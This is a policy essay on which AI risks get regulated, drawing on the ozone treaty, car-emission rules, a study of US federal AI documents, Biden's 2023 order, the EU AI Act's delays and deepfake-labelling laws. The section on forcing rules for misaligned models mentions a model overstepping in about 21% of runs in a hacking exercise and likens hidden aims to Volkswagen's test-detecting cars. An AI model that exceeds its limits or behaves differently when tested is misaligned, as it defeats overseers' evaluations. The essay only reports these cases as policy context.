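*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives more weight to DuPont's commercial interests in explaining its support for a CFC treaty than to the science the company cited. CFCs had become a low-margin business, and DuPont expected strict American rules if there was no treaty. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them, but this market depended on governments banning the cheaper CFCs. Buyers had little reason to resist, because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

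Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested the claim that the substitutes were ready. She compared American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes with patents on 28 industrial chemicals that have similar uses but no connection to ozone. The two groups had followed parallel trends before 1987. Afterwards, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents per year, an increase of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. A second method, which treated all the substitutes as a single unit and compared them with a weighted mix of other chemicals, gave an increase of about 135%.

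Dugoua found that patents on the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and that much of the rise came from companies that had never patented in this field. If companies had developed the substitutes secretly and waited to patent them until the treaty made them valuable, there should have been a burst of patents in the months after the signing. DuPont and its rival Allied did file a few patents within weeks that later proved influential, which is some evidence of secret development. Patent counts also don't directly measure cost, and the estimates include the effects of the later amendments and of national laws. Still, the paper, since published in a peer-reviewed journal as Dugoua (2025), makes it hard to argue that companies already had finished substitutes. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but nobody had made most of them into products.

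### Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers an explanation closer to the cost view. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the United States championed the ozone treaty and rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because American officials expected the first to be a bargain for their country and the second a bad deal. He uses estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

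| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Cost per dollar of benefit | Under 1 cent | $27 |

The Montreal benefits came mostly from preventing over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The United States would have gained even by acting alone, with benefits of $1,373 billion for the same cost. Kyoto placed no limits on China or India, and by one prominent estimate would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein argues only that these figures reflect what officials believed, not that they are correct. They depend heavily on the weight given to the distant future.

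Benefits explain much more of the gap between the treaties than costs do. Kyoto's expected cost was about 15 times Montreal's, but Montreal's expected benefit was about 300 times Kyoto's. If Kyoto had cost only $21 billion, it would still have failed the test. So Sunstein's account supports the ratio C / R in the enactment condition, but gives little support to the idea that cost alone separates regulated risks from neglected ones.

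The costs in the table were also forecasts. The EPA reports that the phase-out of the main ozone-depleting chemicals was four to six years faster and cost 30% less than people had predicted in 1990. Sunstein acknowledges that the protocol may have forced the development of some of the technology.

Dugoua reconciles the two accounts with a simple model in which each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper:

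cₜ = cₜ₋₁ × (1 − r)^qₜ₋₁

Here c is the cost of cutting one more unit, q is the amount cut in the previous period and r is the rate of learning. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a rule passes if its cost per unit of risk removed is below 1.5, as in the earlier examples. Halving emissions costs 1.2 per unit and a full ban costs 2.4, so only the halving rule can pass at first. If halving emissions counts as five units of cuts and r is 10%, the ban's cost then falls to 2.4 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.4, and it can pass too. Without the first rule, q is zero and the ban's cost stays at 2.4 indefinitely. Someone who looked only at the starting costs would wrongly predict that the ban would never pass.

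### When forcing works

In 1990 California tried to force new technology again by requiring that zero-emission vehicles make up a tenth of new car sales roughly a decade later. Batteries were not good enough, and the state revised the rule several times and scaled it back. Miller and Solomon still defend the rule because the research it prompted helped bring hybrid cars to market. That research may have helped electric cars too, but they didn't reach large numbers of buyers until long after the original deadline.

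Forcing works best with few regulated firms, a target that a regulator can measure, a credible threat and a technology that is close to ready. These four conditions seem to separate the successes from this case. The comparison with AI below is tentative because a few cases cannot show which condition matters most, and because people remember successful rules better than abandoned ones.

| Case | Firms | Target | Threat | Technology when the rule passed |
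|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1970 | A handful | Grams per mile | Loss of sales, softened by delays | Early, with usable catalysts within five years |
| CFCs, 1987 | Fewer than six major producers | Tonnes | Trade bans | Known compounds, about five years from volume sales |
| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | A handful | Share of sales | Weakened by repeated revisions | Batteries far from ready |
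| Misaligned frontier models | A handful | None for undetected aims | Plausible | Promising for testable failures only |
| Open weights | Many, in several countries | Partial | Weak across borders | Data filtering works in small models |

Making a credible threat is harder than it looks. The court in 1973 was worried about jobs and the economy, and everyone knew that the government would not close the car industry. Ruckelshaus made a threat he could carry out by starting with a tenth of the market. The Montreal Protocol's threat was more convincing because the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, so producers could not escape the rules by moving. Companies also learn from delays that deadlines can move, and the EU has already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

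### A forcing rule for misaligned models

Frontier developers are few enough to meet the condition on numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) have proposed regulating the largest developers as companies, rather than by model or use. The threat of regulation is also plausible, as the June export controls on two Anthropic models showed.

The obstacle to a forcing rule is setting its target. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI (2026) wants minimum federal standards that define "adequate", with independent checks. Those standards would be a forcing rule if they demanded more than developers can now achieve. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but those limits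 would not measure misalignment.

A rule like the one on car exhausts would have to specify a behaviour, the test conditions, a maximum rate, a date, an independent tester and a penalty. Claude Mythos 5, for example, overstepped in about 21% of its runs in the British hacking exercise, so a 90% cut would mean a rate of 2.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a model was below that rate, a tester would need about 142 runs with no violations, which is feasible. But if the law required fewer than one catastrophic act in a million runs, the tester would need about three million clean runs, each realistic enough that the model might commit such an act.

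Even that would not be enough if a model could recognise the test. In 2015, car regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Regulators could discover this by measuring exhaust on the road, but there is no equivalent way yet to check an AI system for hidden aims.

So it looks possible for rules to force developers to create mitigations for misbehaviour they can already test for. For undetected aims, a legislature could set a deadline, but it couldn't specify what companies had to achieve by then.

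### A forcing rule for open weights

For open-weight models, the rule could require that a model still give no useful help with dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons, after skilled testers have spent a fixed amount of time and computing power retraining it. The rule would have to specify the tasks, the testers' time and computing power, the size of model covered and the deadline. The obvious way to comply is to filter the training data, which has been proven only on a small scale, roughly as CFC substitutes had been in 1986.

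Enforcing the rule across borders is a bigger problem than the technology. If producers of 90% of CFCs comply, emissions fall by about 90%. But if 18 of 20 AI developers publish only resistant models, someone planning an attack can download a model from one of the other two. If those models are equally capable, the rule has removed almost none of the risk. Governments would need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, perhaps a ban on hosting or selling services built on models that fail the test. That would put pressure on developers who want business customers, but it would do little about people copying model files privately or developers who don't need foreign customers.

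### How a forecast could cause neglect

If rules often force mitigation costs down, present costs are a poor guide to future rules. Using them to set priorities may also do harm. Suppose advisers rank AI risks by mitigation cost and tell lawmakers to start with the cheapest. Developers then expect no rules on the expensive risks and spend less on mitigating them, so the costs stay high and the ranking is the same the next year. The forecast that those risks would go unregulated comes true partly because people acted on it.

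The first half of this happened at DuPont, which ended its research programme when regulation became unlikely and later cited the lack of incentives as the reason substitutes were not on sale. The parallel with AI is imperfect because developers have their own reasons to work on misalignment. A model that deceives its users is a worse product, and some of the people who build these systems are afraid of them. The worry is probably more serious for open-weight models, because a developer gains little from making them resistant to changes by strangers.

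Defenders of the cost prediction can reasonably reply that governments usually force only what they believe is nearly feasible. Montreal's first targets were modest, and Dugoua says they "encoded what the industry thought feasible over a reasonable period". DuPont had already given a five-year timeline when diplomats agreed on the cuts. Ruckelshaus required catalysts only on the scale that Ford and General Motors had said they could manage. The 1970 law is the hardest case for this reply, given Muskie's remark about the impossible, but Congress included a way to delay the standards and later postponed them itself.

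This reply changes the prediction so that it depends on the cost lawmakers expect by the deadline, rather than the cost on the day they vote. The revised prediction fits the history better, but it is harder to test, because anyone can say afterwards that lawmakers must have expected the cost to fall. A fair test needs forecasts made before the vote, such as DuPont's five-year estimate.

For AI, the revised prediction differs from the original mainly on mitigating testable misbehaviour and filtering training data. Both are expensive or unproven for frontier models today, but a legislator could reasonably expect them to become cheap within a few years, so a strict rule with a later deadline would not be surprising. Nobody has offered a credible date by which hidden aims will be detectable, and both versions predict that regulators will neglect that risk.

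## Comparing many risks under the same lawmaker

If one country requires labels on synthetic content and another does nothing about misaligned models, the reason could be the cost of the mitigations or any other difference between the two governments. When a single government treats the two risks differently, its constitution and general attitude to technology can't be the reason. Public concern and organised opposition still vary from risk to risk, so comparing risks under one government holds politics only roughly constant. American federal documents since 2020, an American executive order of 2023 and a European law of 2026 each make such a comparison possible.

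### What American federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include laws, bills, regulations, executive orders and agency papers, and all of them come from an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

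A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of 24 risks. A risk scored 1 if the document did not address it, 2 if the document mentioned it in no more than a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if the document set out measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. The document had to address the risk itself, so describing an agency's oversight structure did not count as covering failed oversight. The table shows ten of the 24 risks. "Mentions" combines scores of 2 and 3, and "detailed" means a score of 3.

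| Risk | Mentions | Detailed | Share of mentions that are detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 | 38% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
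| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 9 | 1 | 11% |

(An appendix to the study prints the definitions of the fraud and cyberattack categories under each other's names. If the model used them that way round, those two rows should change places, which would not alter much.)

Misalignment, listed here as AI pursuing its own goals, appears in one in 18 documents. The dangerous capabilities category probably also includes some concern about misalignment, since it covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people.

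The order roughly fits the earlier list of mitigation costs, as far as the two can be matched. Classifiers cheaply reduce the help hosted models give with weapons, and the category of cyberattacks and weapons has one of the highest shares of detailed treatment. Fraud and disinformation, where labels cost each company little, also get a lot of attention. Misalignment, which includes the one risk for which the list gives no price, gets little. But the study has no separate category for open weights, so its weapons category combines misuse that is cheap to prevent with misuse that is very expensive to prevent.

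Two rows fit the cost prediction badly. Federal documents mention the security of AI systems more often than any other risk, although Greenblatt expects that protecting those systems from the most capable nation-states would badly damage a company's productivity. Environmental harm gets almost no detailed coverage, although a data centre's electricity use is easy to meter. A duty to report that use would not be expensive, though cutting it might be.

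Misalignment also does not seem to be neglected mainly because it lacks a remedy. Detailed documents on cyberattacks and weapons outnumber those on misalignment by 4.8 to 1, because federal documents mention cyberattacks and weapons 2.95 times as often and those mentions are 1.63 times as likely to be detailed (2.95 × 1.63 ≈ 4.8). Misalignment gets few mentions, and the share of those mentions with detail is close to the average of about 30% for all 24 risks. If officials worried about misalignment but had nothing to prescribe, we would expect many mentions and little detail. The share for misalignment rests on only ten documents, and rescoring four of them would move it to 16% or 37%.

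### The "existing category" explanation

Hung and colleagues offer another explanation that competes with cost. They think that risks matching an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security, tend to get wider coverage and more operational detail. Risks from interactions between AI systems have no such template. An established category may help because an official writing about AI security can borrow terms, procedures and a responsible agency from the rules for other software, whereas no agency has a division for software that deceives its owner.

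Familiarity is hard to separate from cost as an explanation, because an established category of risk usually comes with mature mitigations. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a risk that is familiar but expensive to reduce, or new but cheap to reduce.

The study's figures support only half of the explanation based on familiarity. Security and privacy come up far more often than misalignment, but the share of those mentions that are detailed is 22% for security and 26% for privacy, no higher than the 26% for misalignment. Familiarity seems to affect whether officials think of a risk more than how thoroughly they deal with it. Environmental harm also fits the explanation poorly, since it gets little coverage even though governments have regulated pollution for decades. Hung and colleagues attribute the thin coverage of environmental and most socioeconomic risks to disagreement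 about values and about who should bear the costs, which is closer to the view that the distribution of costs determines which rules pass.

An established category can also reduce the number of AI documents. Experts surveyed in late 2025 rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk mention finance. Finance is already heavily regulated, and the archive mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Officials may see little need for a new document where an existing law already works. Established categories can therefore explain either high or low coverage, so anyone using them to forecast would have to say in advance which to expect.

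The corpus is also limited as evidence about regulation because it includes proposals, which impose no costs unless they pass. The cost prediction is about rules that pass, so risks that are expensive to mitigate should appear more often in proposals than in laws. That makes 38 mentions of misalignment look especially low, but it also suggests that something other than cost, perhaps novelty, kept the number down. The study also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order, and a detailed passage may not require companies to do anything.

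The scoring is also provisional. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic check of the method was under way in 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reported similar extremes for more than 950 documents, but it used the same archive and the same model, so it adds little independent support. The corpus ends in January 2026, so it can't show whether the Hugging Face break-in that July led officials to write more about misalignment.

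### Four risks in one executive order

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with all four test cases, so the same president decided on the same day how strongly to act on each.

Biden told the Commerce Department to report within 240 days on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, and then to write guidance. The White House budget office would tell federal agencies how to label their own content, but no company had to label anything.

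He went further on customer verification. The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule making American cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and 180 days to propose a rule making their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Both instructions contributed to the 2024 proposal whose costs the hosting industry disputed. The order also called for a framework to encourage makers of synthetic DNA to screen purchases and customers. Makers would not have to follow it, but federally funded scientists would have to buy from makers that did.

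The firmest demand was on developers of frontier models. Within 90 days, Commerce had to require them to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or replicate itself. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

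Open weights got a public consultation and a report to the president, due within 270 days.

| Subject | Demand on companies, if carried out | Level | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | None | 0 | Instructions to agencies lapsed with the order |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks and reports, under a later rule | 2 | Proposed in January 2024, still not final in March 2025 |
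| Frontier models | Reports on training, security and tests | 1 | Order behind the duty revoked; voluntary access instead from June 2026 |
| Open weights | None | 0 | Commerce delivered its report in July 2024 |

Cost explains these levels poorly. Labels were the cheapest measure for companies, yet companies had no duty to use them. The most immediate duty fell on developers of frontier models, whose risk was the most expensive to reduce. Defenders of the cost prediction can reply that reporting a risk is cheap even when reducing it is expensive, and that level 1 counts as neglect. This explains the treatment of frontier models, but not the lack of a duty to label.

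Legal power explains the order better. A president generally needs a statute to impose a duty on companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, for the frontier reports. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the cloud rules. He cited no comparable power for labels or open weights. This resembles the existing-category explanation, except that the government already had a power rather than a procedure. It also makes the order weak evidence of what Congress would have done.

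### After the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including both its cheap and its costly provisions. The revocation seems to reflect the change of party in power rather than a judgement about the cost of each measure.

The cloud rule had the best chance of surviving. As Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out, it also rested on an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. But ETO AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still listed it as a proposal. This counts against the cost prediction, which was level 2 for very large purchases of computing power. It fits the view that organised providers can block a rule they would have to pay for, though nobody has shown that their objections stopped this one.

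The Commerce Department returned to cloud customers in November 2026, this time with an export licensing rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the rule to stop companies from getting round American export controls by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre can hardly comply without finding out who its customers are and who owns them. The rule is level 3, stricter than the 2024 proposal.

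Nothing suggests that customer checks had become cheaper in the meantime. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. That supports the alarm explanation, at least for the timing. Morrison Foerster noted that people had generally expected some of the changes, so officials may have had parts of the rule ready beforehand, as Kingdon's account would predict. The rule is an imperfect test, though, because it targets Chinese access to American chips rather than anonymous misuse.

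For frontier models, a voluntary request took the place of the duty to report. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The formal level of regulation had fallen even though the models had become far more capable since 2023.

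### What the EU delayed

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties start on different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of those dates and added a ban. The legislators negotiated cheap and costly duties together and explained some of their reasons in the preamble.

| Part of the AI Act | Change | Was there agreed guidance on how to comply? |
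|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as in education or policing | Delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 | No, standards were late |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | Delayed 12 months, to 2 August 2028 | No, standards were late |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content | Delayed four months, to 2 December 2026, only for systems on the market before 2 August | Yes, a code of practice from June 2026 |
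| Duties on general-purpose models | Left in place | Yes, a code of practice from 2025 |
| "Nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without consent | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Only examples of suitable safeguards |

The preamble gives missing standards and rising costs as a single reason for delaying the high-risk rules. A technical standard specifies which tests and records will satisfy the law. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and may pay for tests that a regulator later rejects. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

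Marking helps to separate the two explanations because the technology is still immature. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board concluded that no single technique meets all of the law's requirements. Reliable methods for text are especially scarce. But by June companies had a code with instructions to combine techniques, and the legislators granted only a short delay, with none for new systems. Marking is also cheap for developers, so cost and available guidance both predict this result.

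The two explanations lead to different predictions about general-purpose models. The most capable of these models carry risks that are very expensive to reduce, so the cost explanation suggests that legislators looking for burdens to lift would start there. Legislators left the duties for these models unchanged. Developers had already had a code of practice for a year, which fits the missing-standards explanation. However, the duties already applied, and a legislature may find it harder to withdraw a rule that companies have paid to follow than to postpone one that hasn't taken effect.

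Lawmakers weakened at least one duty that was already in force. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, which lowers the duty from level 3 to level 2 on the five-step scale. Staff training is cheap compared with most of what the Act requires, but the preamble calls the old duty an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms.

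The preamble may not give the full reason for the new dates. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, called the Commission's proposal "an attempt at de-regulation under the pretext of cutting red tape". The dates are also fixed, whenever the standards are finished. If the standards were ready early in 2027, the duties for high-risk uses would still not apply until December, though some of that time would be reasonable preparation.

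The existing-category explanation only partly fits these cases. AI inside lifts and surgical robots falls under product-safety law, one of the most established categories in Europe, yet it was given the latest date of all. Legislators moved most of the AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act and into the existing machinery law, where they must apply by August 2028. An established category seems to have affected which law contains a requirement more than how soon the requirement applies.

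### Anger and the nudification ban

The ban has a different history from the rest of the law because it was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. Around the new year, people used Grok, the AI system built into X, to digitally undress real people in photographs. Eunews cites a campaign group's estimate that Grok produced three million sexually explicit images in eleven days. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, called for a ban, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported.

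Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May, 112 days later. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, described the ban as one of the most widely supported measures in the package. The scandal meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the Hugging Face break-in does, because it had many identifiable victims. It also came while a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament, so supporters of the ban didn't need a new one.

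Public anger is the best explanation for this part of the Omnibus, because the cost of a ban can hardly have changed between November and May. Under the law, companies may no longer sell systems intended to make such images in the EU. The law also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them and that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This is level 4 for nudification apps and closer to level 3 for ordinary image generators. The lack of a technical standard for what counts as adequate did not stop legislators from adopting the law. The preamble only lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training models to refuse and filtering what they produce.

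The low cost to makers of ordinary image generators, who can use safeguards that already exist, probably still made the ban easier to pass. Nudification apps would lose their whole business, but few people with influence wanted to defend them. In the enactment condition, S × R > W × C, very weak opposition makes cost almost irrelevant. If concern is 3 and the rule removes 1 unit of risk, opposition of 2 blocks any rule that costs 1.5 or more. With opposition of 0.1, the rule can cost almost 30 and still pass. The same anger might have had much less effect against a use of AI that large companies or ordinary voters valued.

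## Labels and customer verification: were the cheap mitigations required?

If cheap mitigations get regulated first, lawmakers should have found it easy to require labels and identity checks. Both cost most companies little per product or customer, and some companies used both before any AI law required them. The prediction has held up better for labels, which China, the EU and several other jurisdictions now require. Identity checks on buyers of computing power and synthetic DNA have mostly stayed voluntary. The one strict American rule that depends on such checks came out 18 days after a newspaper reported a suspected Chinese spy plot.

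### Who must label what in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Providers have to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers have to disclose that a deepfake they publish is AI-generated. They have to do the same for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has checked it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Someone who makes a deepfake outside any professional activity doesn't count as a deployer.

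The labelling duties on deployers have applied since 2 August 2026. The duty to mark content has applied to new systems since the same date, but providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's global turnover. The Act also sets a figure of €15 million, and the limit for all but small companies is the higher of the two, which is the percentage when annual turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of €3 billion, far more than it costs to add a watermark.

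In June the European Commission published a code of practice on how to comply. The code is voluntary (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act*, 2026). It has one set of four commitments for providers and another for deployers, plus standard EU icons. A company that doesn't sign has to show regulators that its own methods are adequate. According to the law firm Reed Smith, authorities will mostly check signatories against the code, and may count adherence in a company's favour when setting a fine. The code probably makes an already cheap duty cheaper, since a company can follow a list instead of working out what the law means.

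The Commission's final guidelines, published on 20 July, narrow the duty to mark content. Providers don't have to mark translations, source code, short outputs or content that passes only between machines. The guidelines are stricter about advertising. An advertiser can put a real product in front of an AI-generated background without a label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Anyone who posts a deepfake on the open internet may be covered if people in the EU use it, even if the poster wasn't targeting them.

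Platforms received light duties. Reed Smith notes that a platform which only carries other people's content is not a deployer, and the guidelines only encourage it to help with labels. (A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists deepfake marking among the measures the largest platforms may need to take.) The view that rules follow the distribution of costs predicted lighter duties for platforms than for developers, while the cost view doesn't distinguish between the two.

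On the five-step scale, the duty to disclose deepfakes is level 2. Providers' duty to mark AI-generated content is somewhere between 2 and 3, because the Act requires the marking to be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A company could mark everything it generates and still fail to comply if the marks were too easily lost.

### Labelling duties elsewhere

China's rules for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the EU's. Companies that generate content have to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a label that people can see or hear wherever the content might mislead them. Platforms have to check for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If there isn't one, but the user declares the content as AI-generated or the platform's software detects signs of AI, the platform has to mark it as possible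 or suspected synthetic content. A company can supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the company must keep a record for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users a visible one, and supply a free tool for detecting content made by their own generators. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In October 2025 the state delayed the start date from January to August 2026 and added later duties for large platforms and for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

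| Jurisdiction | Who has to act | Start date | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI companies, platforms and users | 1 September 2025 | 2 |
| South Korea | AI companies | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | 2 |
| India | AI tools and platforms | 20 February 2026 | 2 |
| California | Large AI companies, then large platforms from 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 |
| European Union | AI companies and professional users | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | 2, close to 3 for AI companies |
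| United States, federal law | Nobody | None | 0 |

This matches the cost view's prediction that labels, a level 2 duty, would be required "early and in many jurisdictions". The other two views predicted much the same, so the result doesn't help us choose among the three. China's government also had its own reasons to require labels, since it already controls online content closely and labels make the source of a post easier to trace.

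The last row is more informative. The leading American AI companies sell the same products in Europe and California as in the rest of the country, so a federal duty to mark content would cost them almost nothing extra. With C near zero, the enactment condition, S × R > W × C, should be met despite nearly any opposition, yet Congress hasn't passed such a duty. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act instead, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The alarm view predicted that lawmakers would start with scandalous uses such as sexual deepfakes.

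### Whether people label, and what labels achieve

The EU's marking duty is too recent for good evidence on compliance. Before it applied, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 popular AI image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and judged that only 38% marked their output adequately in machine-readable form. This suggests that low cost alone was not enough to make companies act. Marks also get lost later, as the publication Indicator found when it tested labels on major platforms.

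American election advertising gives a rough idea of how often people disclose AI use when the law requires little of them. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. Fortune reported that month that more than 70% of them, or at least 155, did not disclose it.

No federal law requires such a disclosure, state laws mostly cover deceptive portrayals of candidates, and some of the videos only used AI in place of stock footage, so this figure doesn't measure how often campaigns broke the law. It may also understate how often they leave AI use undisclosed, because researchers can easily spot a video that discloses its use of AI and will miss some that don't. The finding does suggest that campaigns won't label their videos just because a label is almost free. Labeling an attack advertisement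 gives viewers a reason to doubt it, and an engineer's estimate of what the label costs doesn't include that drawback.

The benefit to viewers is less clear. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages arguing for a policy and told some of them that AI had written the text. Most of those people believed the label, but the messages persuaded them about as much as everyone else. The experiment is a poor guide to deepfakes, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a fake video of a candidate is false evidence. Still, it shows that people can believe a label without being much less persuaded by the content.

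The duties also do little to stop fraudsters, who can choose tools that don't mark their output. So lawmakers seem to have required labels without knowing whether labels reduce deception much, or do so cheaply. This fits the cost view if legislators respond to the cost per company, but fits badly if they respond to the ratio C / R.

### The cloud proposal that stalled

The American attempt to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers is almost six years old. Trump's January 2021 order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule, but the department took three years. According to the proposal (Department of Commerce, 2024), the department also had to ask for public comments, which gave the hosting industry a formal chance to object.

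In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* said the Commerce Department might update its customer verification proposal by the end of the year. It was still only a proposal the following March, and there is no sign that Commerce ever issued a final version. Two analyses of a later bill on remote access to chips, the Remote Access Security Act, also suggest that it didn't, because neither treats identity checks as something American cloud companies already had to do for every foreign customer. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists customer verification among the things companies would need in order to comply with the bill, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects the bill to lead to more identity checks.

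In its last days, the Biden administration tried another route, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and it included a new compliance warning for cloud providers (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

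Chinese companies could get around American export controls by renting chips abroad because the Commerce Department said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The November rule, in force since the 19th, partly closes this gap by regulating the chips rather than the rental. Exporters need a licence only if they know that a data centre will provide more than a threshold amount of computing to companies from China or the other places covered. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990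 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H200s would reach the threshold.

That is little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. At full theoretical speed, 760 of these chips would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a model. The rule therefore applies to buyers much smaller than a frontier developer.

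The rule also requires companies to do more than check a passport. A data centre has to trace a customer's owners up to the ultimate parent company. It has to add up what such customers use across all the sites it runs as a single network, so nobody can stay under the threshold by splitting an order between buildings. It also has to keep monitoring its customers, because it can need a licence for chips it already has if it later takes on a Chinese customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's call for "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners. Centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

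This rule targets rivals more than misuse. It covers a Chinese retailer that rents enough chips to forecast its sales, but not a European criminal group that rents the same chips to develop hacking tools. It also seems to apply mainly to data centres abroad, whereas the 2024 proposal was about American cloud companies and their resellers. But the two aims were never fully separate. In 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Chinese competition as a particular focus of that proposal, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*.

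### What the Nvidia scandal changed

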